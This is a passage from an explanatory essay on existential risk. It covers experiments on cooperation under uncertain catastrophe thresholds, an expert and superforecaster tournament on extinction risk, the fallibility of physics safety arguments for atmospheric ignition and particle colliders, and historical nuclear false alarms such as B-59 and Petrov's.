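The chip also protects the nine other members, so the group would gain from buying it even when the range is 100 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would cooperate when the range was narrower than 15.8 chips and fail when it was wider.

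| Threshold | Expected return to the buyer on a €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The prediction held up well. Groups with the narrowest range did even better than the figure of four in ten suggests, because the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, an earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, found that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation in the same way, provided people knew what would prevent the catastrophe.

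The formula also suggests that larger losses would help, because the acceptable range widens as the loss grows. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, buying expensive chips would be in her own interest up to a range of about 158 chips. *Cooperation in the face of disaster* (Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson, 2025) reports an experiment with larger losses that is consistent with this. In it, 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines played 20 rounds in groups of four. In most versions, each round had a 10% or 40% chance of being checked, and a group that had contributed too little in a checked round lost everything it had earned so far. Players gave more when the required contribution was uncertain than when they knew it, and tended towards the top of the range.

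Every player would lose everything in an extinction, so uncertainty about the threshold might do less harm there than in Barrett and Dannenberg's game. But one country's contribution may reduce the risk so little that it would still do better by leaving the effort to others. Nobody has measured that reduction for any of the main existential risks, so we can't tell whether a country would do better by contributing or by leaving the effort to others.

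### Early warnings

If uncertainty is the obstacle, better science might remove it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, using a game close to Milinski's with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Players in groups of six had $40 each, gave up to $4 in each of ten rounds, and lost 90% of their remaining money if their group missed the threshold. Before rounds one and six, they proposed a group target and pledged contributions, but neither was binding.

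Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, two-thirds of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 (the wide warning) or $108–$132 (the narrow one). The table gives the share of groups that contributed at least $120, and the average chance of avoiding catastrophe given what each group contributed and the range it faced.

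| Version | Groups that gave at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Certain threshold | 90% | 90% |
| Uncertain throughout | 30% | 42% |
| Wide warning | 40% | 38% |
| Narrow warning | 70% | 61% |

The wide warning made no clear difference. After the narrow warning, players gave significantly more in the second half of the game, but Hurlstone and colleagues call its effect on whether groups avoided catastrophe unreliable because neither improvement in success was statistically significant. Each version had only ten groups, and a larger experiment might have resolved this.

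Even if the improvement is real, it left groups in considerable danger. After the narrow warning, a total of $132 would have made a group completely safe, but only 20% of groups gave that much. At $120, each player has $20 left and a 50% chance of losing most of it, so she keeps $11 on average. If everyone gave $2 more, each would be sure of keeping $18.

The players may have understood this. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that self-interested players would stop giving once the group's total reached about $125, because each further dollar would cost the giver more than it could be expected to save her. The groups that received the narrow warning gave $124 on average, which was roughly the self-interested amount but not enough to prevent the catastrophe.

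People can also learn from a warning that the danger is closer than they thought. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a follow-up with 750 people online, in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens. When the threshold was known to be 100 tokens, half of the group's total, every group succeeded. When it was known to be 150, only 64% did. Knowing the threshold doesn't guarantee success when prevention takes a large share of the group's resources.

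When the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200, 28% of groups contributed 150 tokens. Other groups started with a threshold between 50 and 150 and learned halfway through that it was close to 150. Of these, 28% reached 150 after a moderately precise warning and 36% after a very precise one. Neither rate was significantly higher than that of the groups that faced the higher range from the start. The warned groups had little time left to respond, since their five players could give at most 100 more tokens in total. A group that had given 60 in the first half needed to give another 90 to reach 150.

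### Pledges and fair shares

Communication helps groups succeed even when promises aren't binding. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and others in which a computer made all the choices for the first three rounds. It had three players give the maximum and three give nothing, which left half the group richer than the other half. When the players took over, the rich ones generally kept giving much less, and groups often failed. In another version, players could announce twice how much they intended to give by the end. This greatly increased the chance of success, because rich players could signal that they would make up the difference and poor players trusted them to do so. An intermediate target halfway through the game also helps, but only modestly.

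*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a similar result. In that experiment, players did better, even in culturally mixed groups, when they could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Free riders ignored the messages, and the improvement came from cooperative players, who were less likely to give up when their group fell behind.

But pledges seem to work best when keeping them is already in the players' interest. Barrett and Dannenberg allowed pledges in every version of their game, and when the threshold was most uncertain, only 18% of players gave as much as they had promised. Questionnaire answers suggest this was because players facing a very uncertain threshold used pledges mainly to get others to contribute, whereas those facing a certain or nearly certain one used them mainly to announce what they would do.

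People can also fail while doing what they consider fair. Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023), in *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, put 240 people into groups of four and gave two members of each group £20 each and the other two £10 each. Each group had to contribute £30, half of its money, to avoid a 50% risk of losing the rest. Before playing, everyone said how much rich and poor members ought to give, and on average these fair shares added up to less than £30. In the game, poorer players gave a larger proportion of their money than richer ones, especially in the groups that succeeded, where the poorer players made up the shortfall.

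### Voting on behalf of later generations

In all these games, the people who pay for prevention also benefit from it. Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson note that cooperation falls when the reward comes later, and with existential risk much of the benefit goes to people who don't exist yet and can never return the favour. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) studied this problem in *Cooperating with the future*, using an "intergenerational goods game".

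Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next group of five. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. The first group loses nothing by emptying the pool, and later groups have no way to reward or punish it.

When players decided individually, groups almost always destroyed the pool, mainly because a minority took far more than a sustainable share. One player can be enough to destroy it. If four people take 10 units each and the fifth takes 11, the pool is gone. In another version, everybody voted on how much to take, and each player received the median vote, which is the middle vote when all are ranked. These groups consistently preserved the pool. If three players vote for 10 and two vote for 20, the median is 10, so even the two who wanted more receive 10. The vote also reassured people who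 were willing to hold back only if others did.

Hauser and colleagues found that voting worked only if it bound everyone. When some players could ignore the result, the pool again ran out.

This is one of the more encouraging findings, and it counts against Persson and Savulescu's claim that voters won't make sacrifices for future people. Most players were willing to leave something for strangers who could never repay them, and a simple rule was enough to restrain the rest. But the sacrifice was small, and everyone knew exactly how much they could safely take. We don't know whether the median voter would be as generous if the safe amount were uncertain, or if leaving enough for others meant giving up something that mattered in daily life.

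### Dangers that nobody has described

In the games described so far, players know what kind of loss they face, even if they don't know when it will come or how to avoid it. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2024) describes Port of Mars, a game in which players don't know what might happen at all.

Five players run a settlement on Mars whose "system health" starts at 100 and falls by 25 points every round through ordinary wear. Each player has ten blocks of time per round to spend on repairs, which restore one point per block, or on personal achievements, which earn points towards winning. The group must therefore spend half its time on repairs just to offset this wear. Each round also brings at least one unexpected event, such as a dust storm or a crop failure, and players don't know in advance which events are possible. Below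 65 points they face two events a round, and below 35 they face three, so a group that neglects repairs gets into trouble faster and faster. If system health reaches zero, everyone dies and nobody wins.

Janssen and colleagues compared groups of students that survived with groups that didn't. The survivors had sent more messages, and their members had scored higher on a test of how much they cared about other people's rewards. Survival wasn't clearly related to whether members disliked risk, whether they thought about the long-term consequences of their decisions, or what they said to one another.

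That last result is a little surprising, because we might expect constructive discussion to help more than chatter. Messages may build trust whatever they contain, or groups that already trust one another may talk more. The comparison can't separate these explanations. All the groups faced unknown events, so we also can't tell whether the surprises made cooperation harder than known dangers would have. Still, the comparison gives some reason to think unfamiliar dangers don't call for an entirely different kind of cooperation.

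### From players to governments

Most of the players were students or online volunteers, and few had more than about €40 at stake. The results could still apply to states, because the incentives in the game can resemble those between states even if the sums don't. Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson also found similar patterns in Sweden and the Philippines. But governments differ from these players in ways that could make cooperation easier or harder.

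Governments deal with one another for decades and can see whether each side keeps its word, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's students made a single decision. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that uncertainty does less damage in repeated games, because their groups had a 42% chance of avoiding catastrophe under uncertainty, compared with almost none in Barrett and Dannenberg's widest version. But much of this difference may come from the ranges of possible thresholds. In Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment, the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, so any contribution improved a group's chances, and the average group total of $101 gave about a 42% chance of avoiding catastrophe. In Barrett and Dannenberg's widest version, the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, so a group had to contribute more than 100 chips before its chances improved at all.

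Governments can also punish one another. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when fear of an uncertain threshold fails to deter free riders, countries have to create penalties themselves, as they did with the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Such penalties can make cooperation worthwhile for each country wherever the threshold lies, so the laboratory games may underestimate cooperation among states that can agree on them. The binding vote in the intergenerational game may achieve less outside the laboratory, because the experimenters enforced it and no authority can force a nuclear power to accept the median vote.

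Governments are fewer than voters, and a few of them matter far more than the rest. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* points out that a large emitter such as China or the United States might find it worthwhile to cut emissions if it were confident that enough others would, since its own cuts could decide whether the world crosses a threshold. This makes cooperation easier than among two hundred equal countries, but it also means that one large country's refusal can be decisive.

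Leaders spend other people's money and need their support. In Milinski (2015), *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, groups of 18 people split into six "countries" of three and played three games in a row. In this line of experiments, players tended to elect selfish representatives, who consistently gave less than their share and left fairer players to make up most of the shortfall. Groups could still reach the target, but only as long as somebody was willing to compensate. If two leaders each waited for the other to give way, neither might do so in time.

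In collective-risk games, contributions add up, so a generous player can make up for a selfish one. This is roughly true of climate change and of paying for vaccine research. But with dangers subject to the unilateralist's curse, extra care in 99 laboratories can't make up for carelessness in the hundredth, so the success rates in these games probably overestimate how often groups would prevent such dangers.

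Experiments can't reproduce the irreversibility of an existential catastrophe, because participants return to their normal lives afterwards. They can even learn from a loss within the game if they keep playing. In Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson's experiment, groups passed 58% of the checks, and those that failed one gave much more from the second round after the failure. Before the first check, the Filipino participants did not give significantly more than people who faced no disasters, and they began to cooperate more only once the checks had started. These groups got better at avoiding disaster partly by experiencing it, and people couldn't learn this way from an existential catastrophe.

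## Forecasting tournaments and expert risk estimates

Because people can't learn from an existential catastrophe after it happens, they have to anticipate it. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and skilled forecasters to estimate the main risks to humanity and debate their answers. Their estimates differed widely, and months of debate barely narrowed the differences.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

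The tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to Bridget Williams, who co-wrote one of the institute's accounts of it, the 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), everyone first made forecasts alone. Experts and superforecasters then discussed their forecasts online in separate groups. After that, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated again and submitted new forecasts.

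The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations as well as for good forecasts. Forecasts for dates after 2030 would take too long to check, so they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say.

Participants estimated the chance of a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and of extinction, defined to include a fall in population to below 5,000. Billions of people would usually survive such a catastrophe and could learn from it. The table combines the overall medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* with figures for particular dangers, most of them from Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute.

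| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The expert figures partly reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement give existential risk a very high priority. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts were more likely to sign up and stay, the median expert in the tournament was more worried than the median expert outside it.

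The format of the question may matter even more. In a parallel survey of college graduates, asking for odds (such as one in 10,000) instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. The medians of 5% and 15% that Coleman and colleagues found among the public may therefore partly reflect the question's format. Experts and superforecasters are more used to thinking about small probabilities, so the format probably affects them less, but the effect would have to be far smaller to be negligible.

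### Why the two sides stayed apart

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much. They say this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence about the future, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their existing views, which is easier when no result will embarrass them. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

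The first of those findings can be read more charitably, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable should make an alarming forecast for 2100 and an ordinary one for 2024. Overestimating how worried other people are is harder to excuse.

The debate may also have worked badly. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. Another would have preferred calls to comment threads.

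A later project by the institute makes explanations of this kind less convincing. It brought together 22 people with opposed views on AI, one group putting the risk by 2100 at about 25% and the other at about 0.1%. They each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and mostly came to understand one another's arguments, but their estimates didn't converge. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but even the best of these could be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

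The two groups disagreed less about the long term, however. Over the next thousand years, the worried group saw a 40% chance of some very bad outcome from AI, including but not limited to extinction, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. They disagreed mainly about timing. A government could reasonably start preparing on either view, but it would have reason to hurry only if it accepted the worried group's view.

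### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts had both underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

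Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts had expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were closer for AI and further off for carbon capture.

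Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

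The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Its success on those questions is no reason to trust it on existential risk, because it would predict no catastrophe every year, including the year one happened.

The institute found that the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. It had hoped that accuracy would indicate whose long-term estimates to believe, so the dispute over extinction remains unresolved. A larger batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Those answers will test forecasts made eight years ahead, which is much shorter than the horizon to 2100.

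### Why skill on short questions may not carry over

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within two years, so they could see what happened and adjust. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

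Tournament questions are also much more clearly defined than real situations, as *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out, because experts write them so that everyone can agree on the answer. A health minister watching an outbreak has to work out which question to ask before she can estimate anything, and tournaments don't test that skill.

Extinction creates a further problem for scoring. Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast $f$ and the outcome $o$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

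$$(f-o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecast of a 6% chance of extinction scores 0.0036, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001, and a forecast of zero gets a perfect score. Nobody could score the forecasts after an extinction, so whenever they are scored, a forecast of zero gets the best score, even if it was reckless.

We would also learn very little from survival about which group was right. If we thought 1% and 6% were equally likely to be the correct risk, and set aside the selection effect, reaching 2100 safely should raise our confidence in the lower figure from 50% to just over 51%. With ordinary events, forecasters address this problem by pooling hundreds of similar questions, which isn't possible here because there is only one human species.

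Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait, and there is some evidence that people who do well on it also forecast short-term events well. In the tournament, those who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. Hadshar warns against making too much of this. Superforecasters did better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and have talked to one another a lot. The method also can't detect a mistake that everybody shares, such as overlooking a danger, and would reward forecasters for making it.

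### Ord's one in six

Ord estimated that humanity has a one in six chance of suffering an existential catastrophe in the century to 2120. He judged each danger separately, using the evidence he had. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) explains in *Extinction of the human species* that most of the total comes from a one in ten chance of catastrophe from AI that doesn't share human goals. Engineered pandemics add one in thirty, and other man-made dangers make up most of the rest. The table compares some of his figures with the superforecasters' medians.

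| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Any cause | 16.7% | 1% |

Ord's figures should be somewhat higher than the superforecasters' because they cover twenty more years and include permanent collapse and dictatorship. These differences can hardly explain why he and the superforecasters nearly agree about nuclear war but differ more than 300-fold about engineered pathogens. Both could draw on the same decades of history to estimate the risk from nuclear weapons, but for engineered pathogens and AI they had to judge technologies that mostly don't exist yet.

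Ord says his figures are meant to show the right order of magnitude, not precise probabilities. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks they include some guesswork, and reports that Thorstad has criticised the figures for climate change and engineered pandemics as too high. A 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophic risk gave a total similar to Ord's, a 19% risk of extinction before 2100. This agreement is weaker support for Ord's estimate than it seems, because people who study these dangers read one another's work and may share its errors.

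Ord's estimate expresses how confident one well-informed person is. It isn't a measured frequency, like the share of smokers who die of lung cancer, and no experiment could confirm it. To produce it, Ord had to guess how well people will respond to each danger, so we can't use it as independent evidence that they respond badly.

Decision-makers still need some estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the situation to the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, when engineers also had no large statistical trials to use. It argues that people who manage risks must regularly work with rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

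A rough estimate is sometimes enough to set priorities. When Hadshar's participants divided an extra $10,000 among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, though the experts thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. But a government choosing between engineered pathogens and nuclear war would get opposite advice from Ord and the superforecasters. Ord rates engineered pathogens as 33 times more dangerous, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war seven times more likely to cause extinction.

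### When the safety argument may be wrong

A physicist's calculation that some disaster has a one in a billion chance holds only if the argument behind it is sound, even though it looks far more reliable than Ord's judgement. Bostrom takes this point from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's *Probing the Improbable* (2008).

In their example, the calculated risk is one in a billion. The chance of a serious flaw is one in a thousand, and if there is a flaw, the chance of disaster is again one in a thousand. The total is

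$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure.

A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. One analysis of biomedical papers suggests that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never come to anyone's notice. Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds:

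- The theory may be inadequate. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from its heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which was far too young because physicists didn't yet know about radioactivity.
- The model may leave something out even if the theory is right, as happened with the lithium in the Castle Bravo bomb.
- Somebody may get the sums wrong. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

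Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping one won't destroy the world, but we have no reason to think it is more dangerous than not dropping it, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also admit that their own argument could be flawed. But even if there is a 90% chance that we should take the calculated risk of one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% still raises the total risk to about one in ten million.

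The formula's weak point is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, because there is usually no evidence about it. That chance may be small, since a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If we put it at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example falls to about two in a billion, and the correction hardly matters. The formula shows where the remaining risk lies, but somebody still has to judge its size, much as Ord did in estimating one in six.

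### Igniting the atmosphere

If Konopinski, Marvin and Teller's report was right, a runaway reaction in the atmosphere was impossible, so the only risk came from the chance that the report was wrong.

Their generous assumption about how readily nitrogen fuses protected them against underestimating that reaction, but not against leaving another reaction out of their model altogether. Castle Bravo shows that such an omission was a real possibility. Nine years after Trinity, some of the best weapons scientists in the world left a reaction out of their calculation for that test, though they had every reason to get it right.

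Suppose the leaders of the Manhattan Project had allowed a one in a hundred chance that the analysis was flawed in this way, and a one in a thousand chance of igniting the atmosphere if it was. The risk would have been one in 100,000, or 23,000 expected deaths among the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, not counting later generations. These figures are invented, and a physicist who understood the calculation could defend much lower ones. Still, they show why "very unlikely" was not enough to decide whether to go ahead, and why Oppenheimer and Compton were right to want more experiments.

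### Collider safety reviews

Physicists faced a similar question when they built high-energy particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State would produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that might convert the ordinary matter around it, and eventually the whole Earth, into matter like itself.

Colliders are usually defended as safe because particles from space have hit the Moon at even higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. However, anything those impacts produce flies off at great speed, while a collider could leave a strangelet almost at rest, with more time to react. An influential 1999 analysis therefore considered collisions in open space. Strangelets from those collisions would slow down, end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them. The analysis concluded from how rarely stars explode that the collider's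 risk was below two in a billion per year.

That argument had about 30 steps. If each had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the argument was supposed to establish. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed out an actual error in the safety case. It had ignored the selection effect, which makes the Earth's own survival weak evidence of safety. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

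The experts had missed a flaw, and the collider was apparently safe anyway. This supports Ord and colleagues' view of how often safety arguments fail, but it also suggests that the chance of disaster after such a failure can be very small. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, other estimates for the same collider ranged from one in 100,000 to one in 50 million.

The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against this. Several theories predict that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, in which case natural collisions would already have produced black holes that got stuck in the Earth and destroyed it. Even if both arguments failed, either the black hole would take longer than the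 Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

This is a much better design than a single long chain, because all three arguments have to fail before there is any danger. If each had a one in a hundred chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The failures aren't fully independent, though, because the same two people made all three arguments and a gap in our understanding of gravity could affect more than one.

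Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned a figure below $10^{-40}$ in a talk. The risk could be that low only if everything in the analysis is correct, and no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

Ord and colleagues calculated how low the risk from the collider would have to be if society were willing to tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive, the total chance of disaster would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were as low as one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low and asked for a further review that included experts from outside physics, though they expected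 the collider to start without one. The collider has since run for years without harm.

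## The record of nuclear near misses

The people who run nuclear forces have had dozens of close calls, whereas the physicists who reviewed colliders had none to study. Declassified documents and memoirs let us follow some of these incidents almost minute by minute. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although rival states have been able to attack each other with them since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Whether this is due to competence or luck depends partly on how close the incidents came to nuclear war.

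### Submarine B-59, October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet navy sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, American ships trapped one of them, B-59, and dropped small explosive charges as a signal to surface. Witnesses disagree about what happened next.

In *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov, who led the team that intercepted radio signals, says the crisis happened while the submarine was submerged. He recalls temperatures of 45 to 50°C and men fainting one after another in the bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, couldn't reach Moscow. After an especially violent explosion, Savitsky ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo, shouting that the war might already have started. He then consulted the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

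According to the National Security Archive (2022), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. American planes flew low over it with searchlights on, firing their cannon. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought he was under attack and called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo. A signaller and his equipment were blocking the stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called him back. Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

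Neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed that exchange. Arkhipov did, but his 1997 talk, published as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, leaves out his role and the nuclear torpedo. In his version, the searchlights blinded the captain, who couldn't give orders until he could see that the plane was firing past the boat. Arkhipov adds that a captain might instinctively have dived, and that once the boat was underwater nobody would have asked whether the plane had been aiming at it.

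On either account, the remaining safeguards were the other officers and the men who had to prepare the torpedo. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* claims that the captain and the political officer could normally have authorised a launch together, and that Arkhipov was aboard by coincidence. Nobody in Moscow could have intervened, and the Americans didn't know about the nuclear torpedo. A launch might not have led to a general nuclear war, but President Kennedy would have had to respond to a nuclear attack on his navy at the worst point of the crisis.

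### The NORAD alarm, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The main contemporary account is a set of memos by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter. Within a minute, officers at other command posts noticed that something was wrong. The warning satellites were working normally and showed no matching launches, and radars had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the screens. In less than six minutes, the members of an emergency conference concluded that the alarm was false and saw no need to call the president.

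Software that simulated an attack was running as a test on NORAD's computers when it somehow passed into the live display. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion.

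Accounts disagree about how far the alert went. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* also says that bomber crews went to their planes. In his memo, Brown denied that any nuclear forces increased their alert. He had a motive to reassure the president, but he also had access to the records. The later writers may have confused this alarm with one in June 1980, when bomber crews started their engines.

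The best-known detail is also doubtful. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that Carter's adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was woken by a phone call at three in the morning, was told that 2,200 missiles were coming, and was a minute from calling Carter when he learned it was a false alarm. Gates places the call to Brzezinski during the 1979 alarm, but Kimball dates it to June 1980. *On June 3, 1980, warning*, a post on an internet forum, says that notes made at the time by Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, raise doubts about whether the call happened.

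*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, describes three levels of conference that came between a warning and a decision. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 first-level conferences about possible threats to North America. Only four events reached the second level, which brought in senior commanders. Nobody had ever convened the third level, which included the president.

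But officers didn't always follow the procedure. Five weeks before the November alarm, a West Coast radar reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the duty officer should technically have started a call that included Brzezinski and Brown. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit, so breaking the rule did no harm.

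### Petrov's alarm, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow where officers had to judge such warnings. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that sunlight caused the error. Near the equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up so that sunlight reflected off high clouds resembled the hot exhaust of missiles.

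Petrov judged the alarm false, mainly because he didn't believe anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. His main reason was sensible but not conclusive, since Soviet leaders feared a small surprise strike on their command centres. Forden and colleagues report that investigators later tried to blame him instead of admitting that the system had gone into service too early.

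War would probably not have followed even if Petrov had confirmed the warning. Several levels of command stood above him, and the radars would soon have detected no missiles. Soviet plans at the time also seem to have required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before anyone launched. If so, a confirmed alarm could at most have led to an order to prepare the forces. Forden and colleagues are less sure, and describe the arrangements for authorising a launch as unclear.

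The political setting makes this uncertainty more worrying. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that some senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike that autumn. Yuri Andropov, who was leading the Soviet Union on the night of Petrov's alarm, had been head of the KGB in 1981, when he told the agency that its main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear attack.

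### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. According to EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, it rose to 1,453 kilometres along a corridor that runs from missile silos in North Dakota to Moscow. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message apparently never reached the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be a missile, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch.

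Most of the evidence for what happened next comes from later statements by officials. The BBC's *Somebody perhaps decided to test us* (2026) quotes the former CIA official Peter Pry, who called this the most dangerous moment of the missile age because no leader had ever before opened such a briefcase in response to what seemed a real threat. But Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) reports from several sources, including a former Russian diplomat, that officials in Moscow quickly recognised the mistake. Podvig also doubts that the episode was as serious as Pry claims.

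Unlike the alarms of 1979 and 1983, this one reached the head of state. However, relations with the West were much better than in 1983, and a single rocket looked even less like the start of a war than five missiles had. The remaining safeguards were Yeltsin's judgement and a few more minutes of radar tracking, which would show that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

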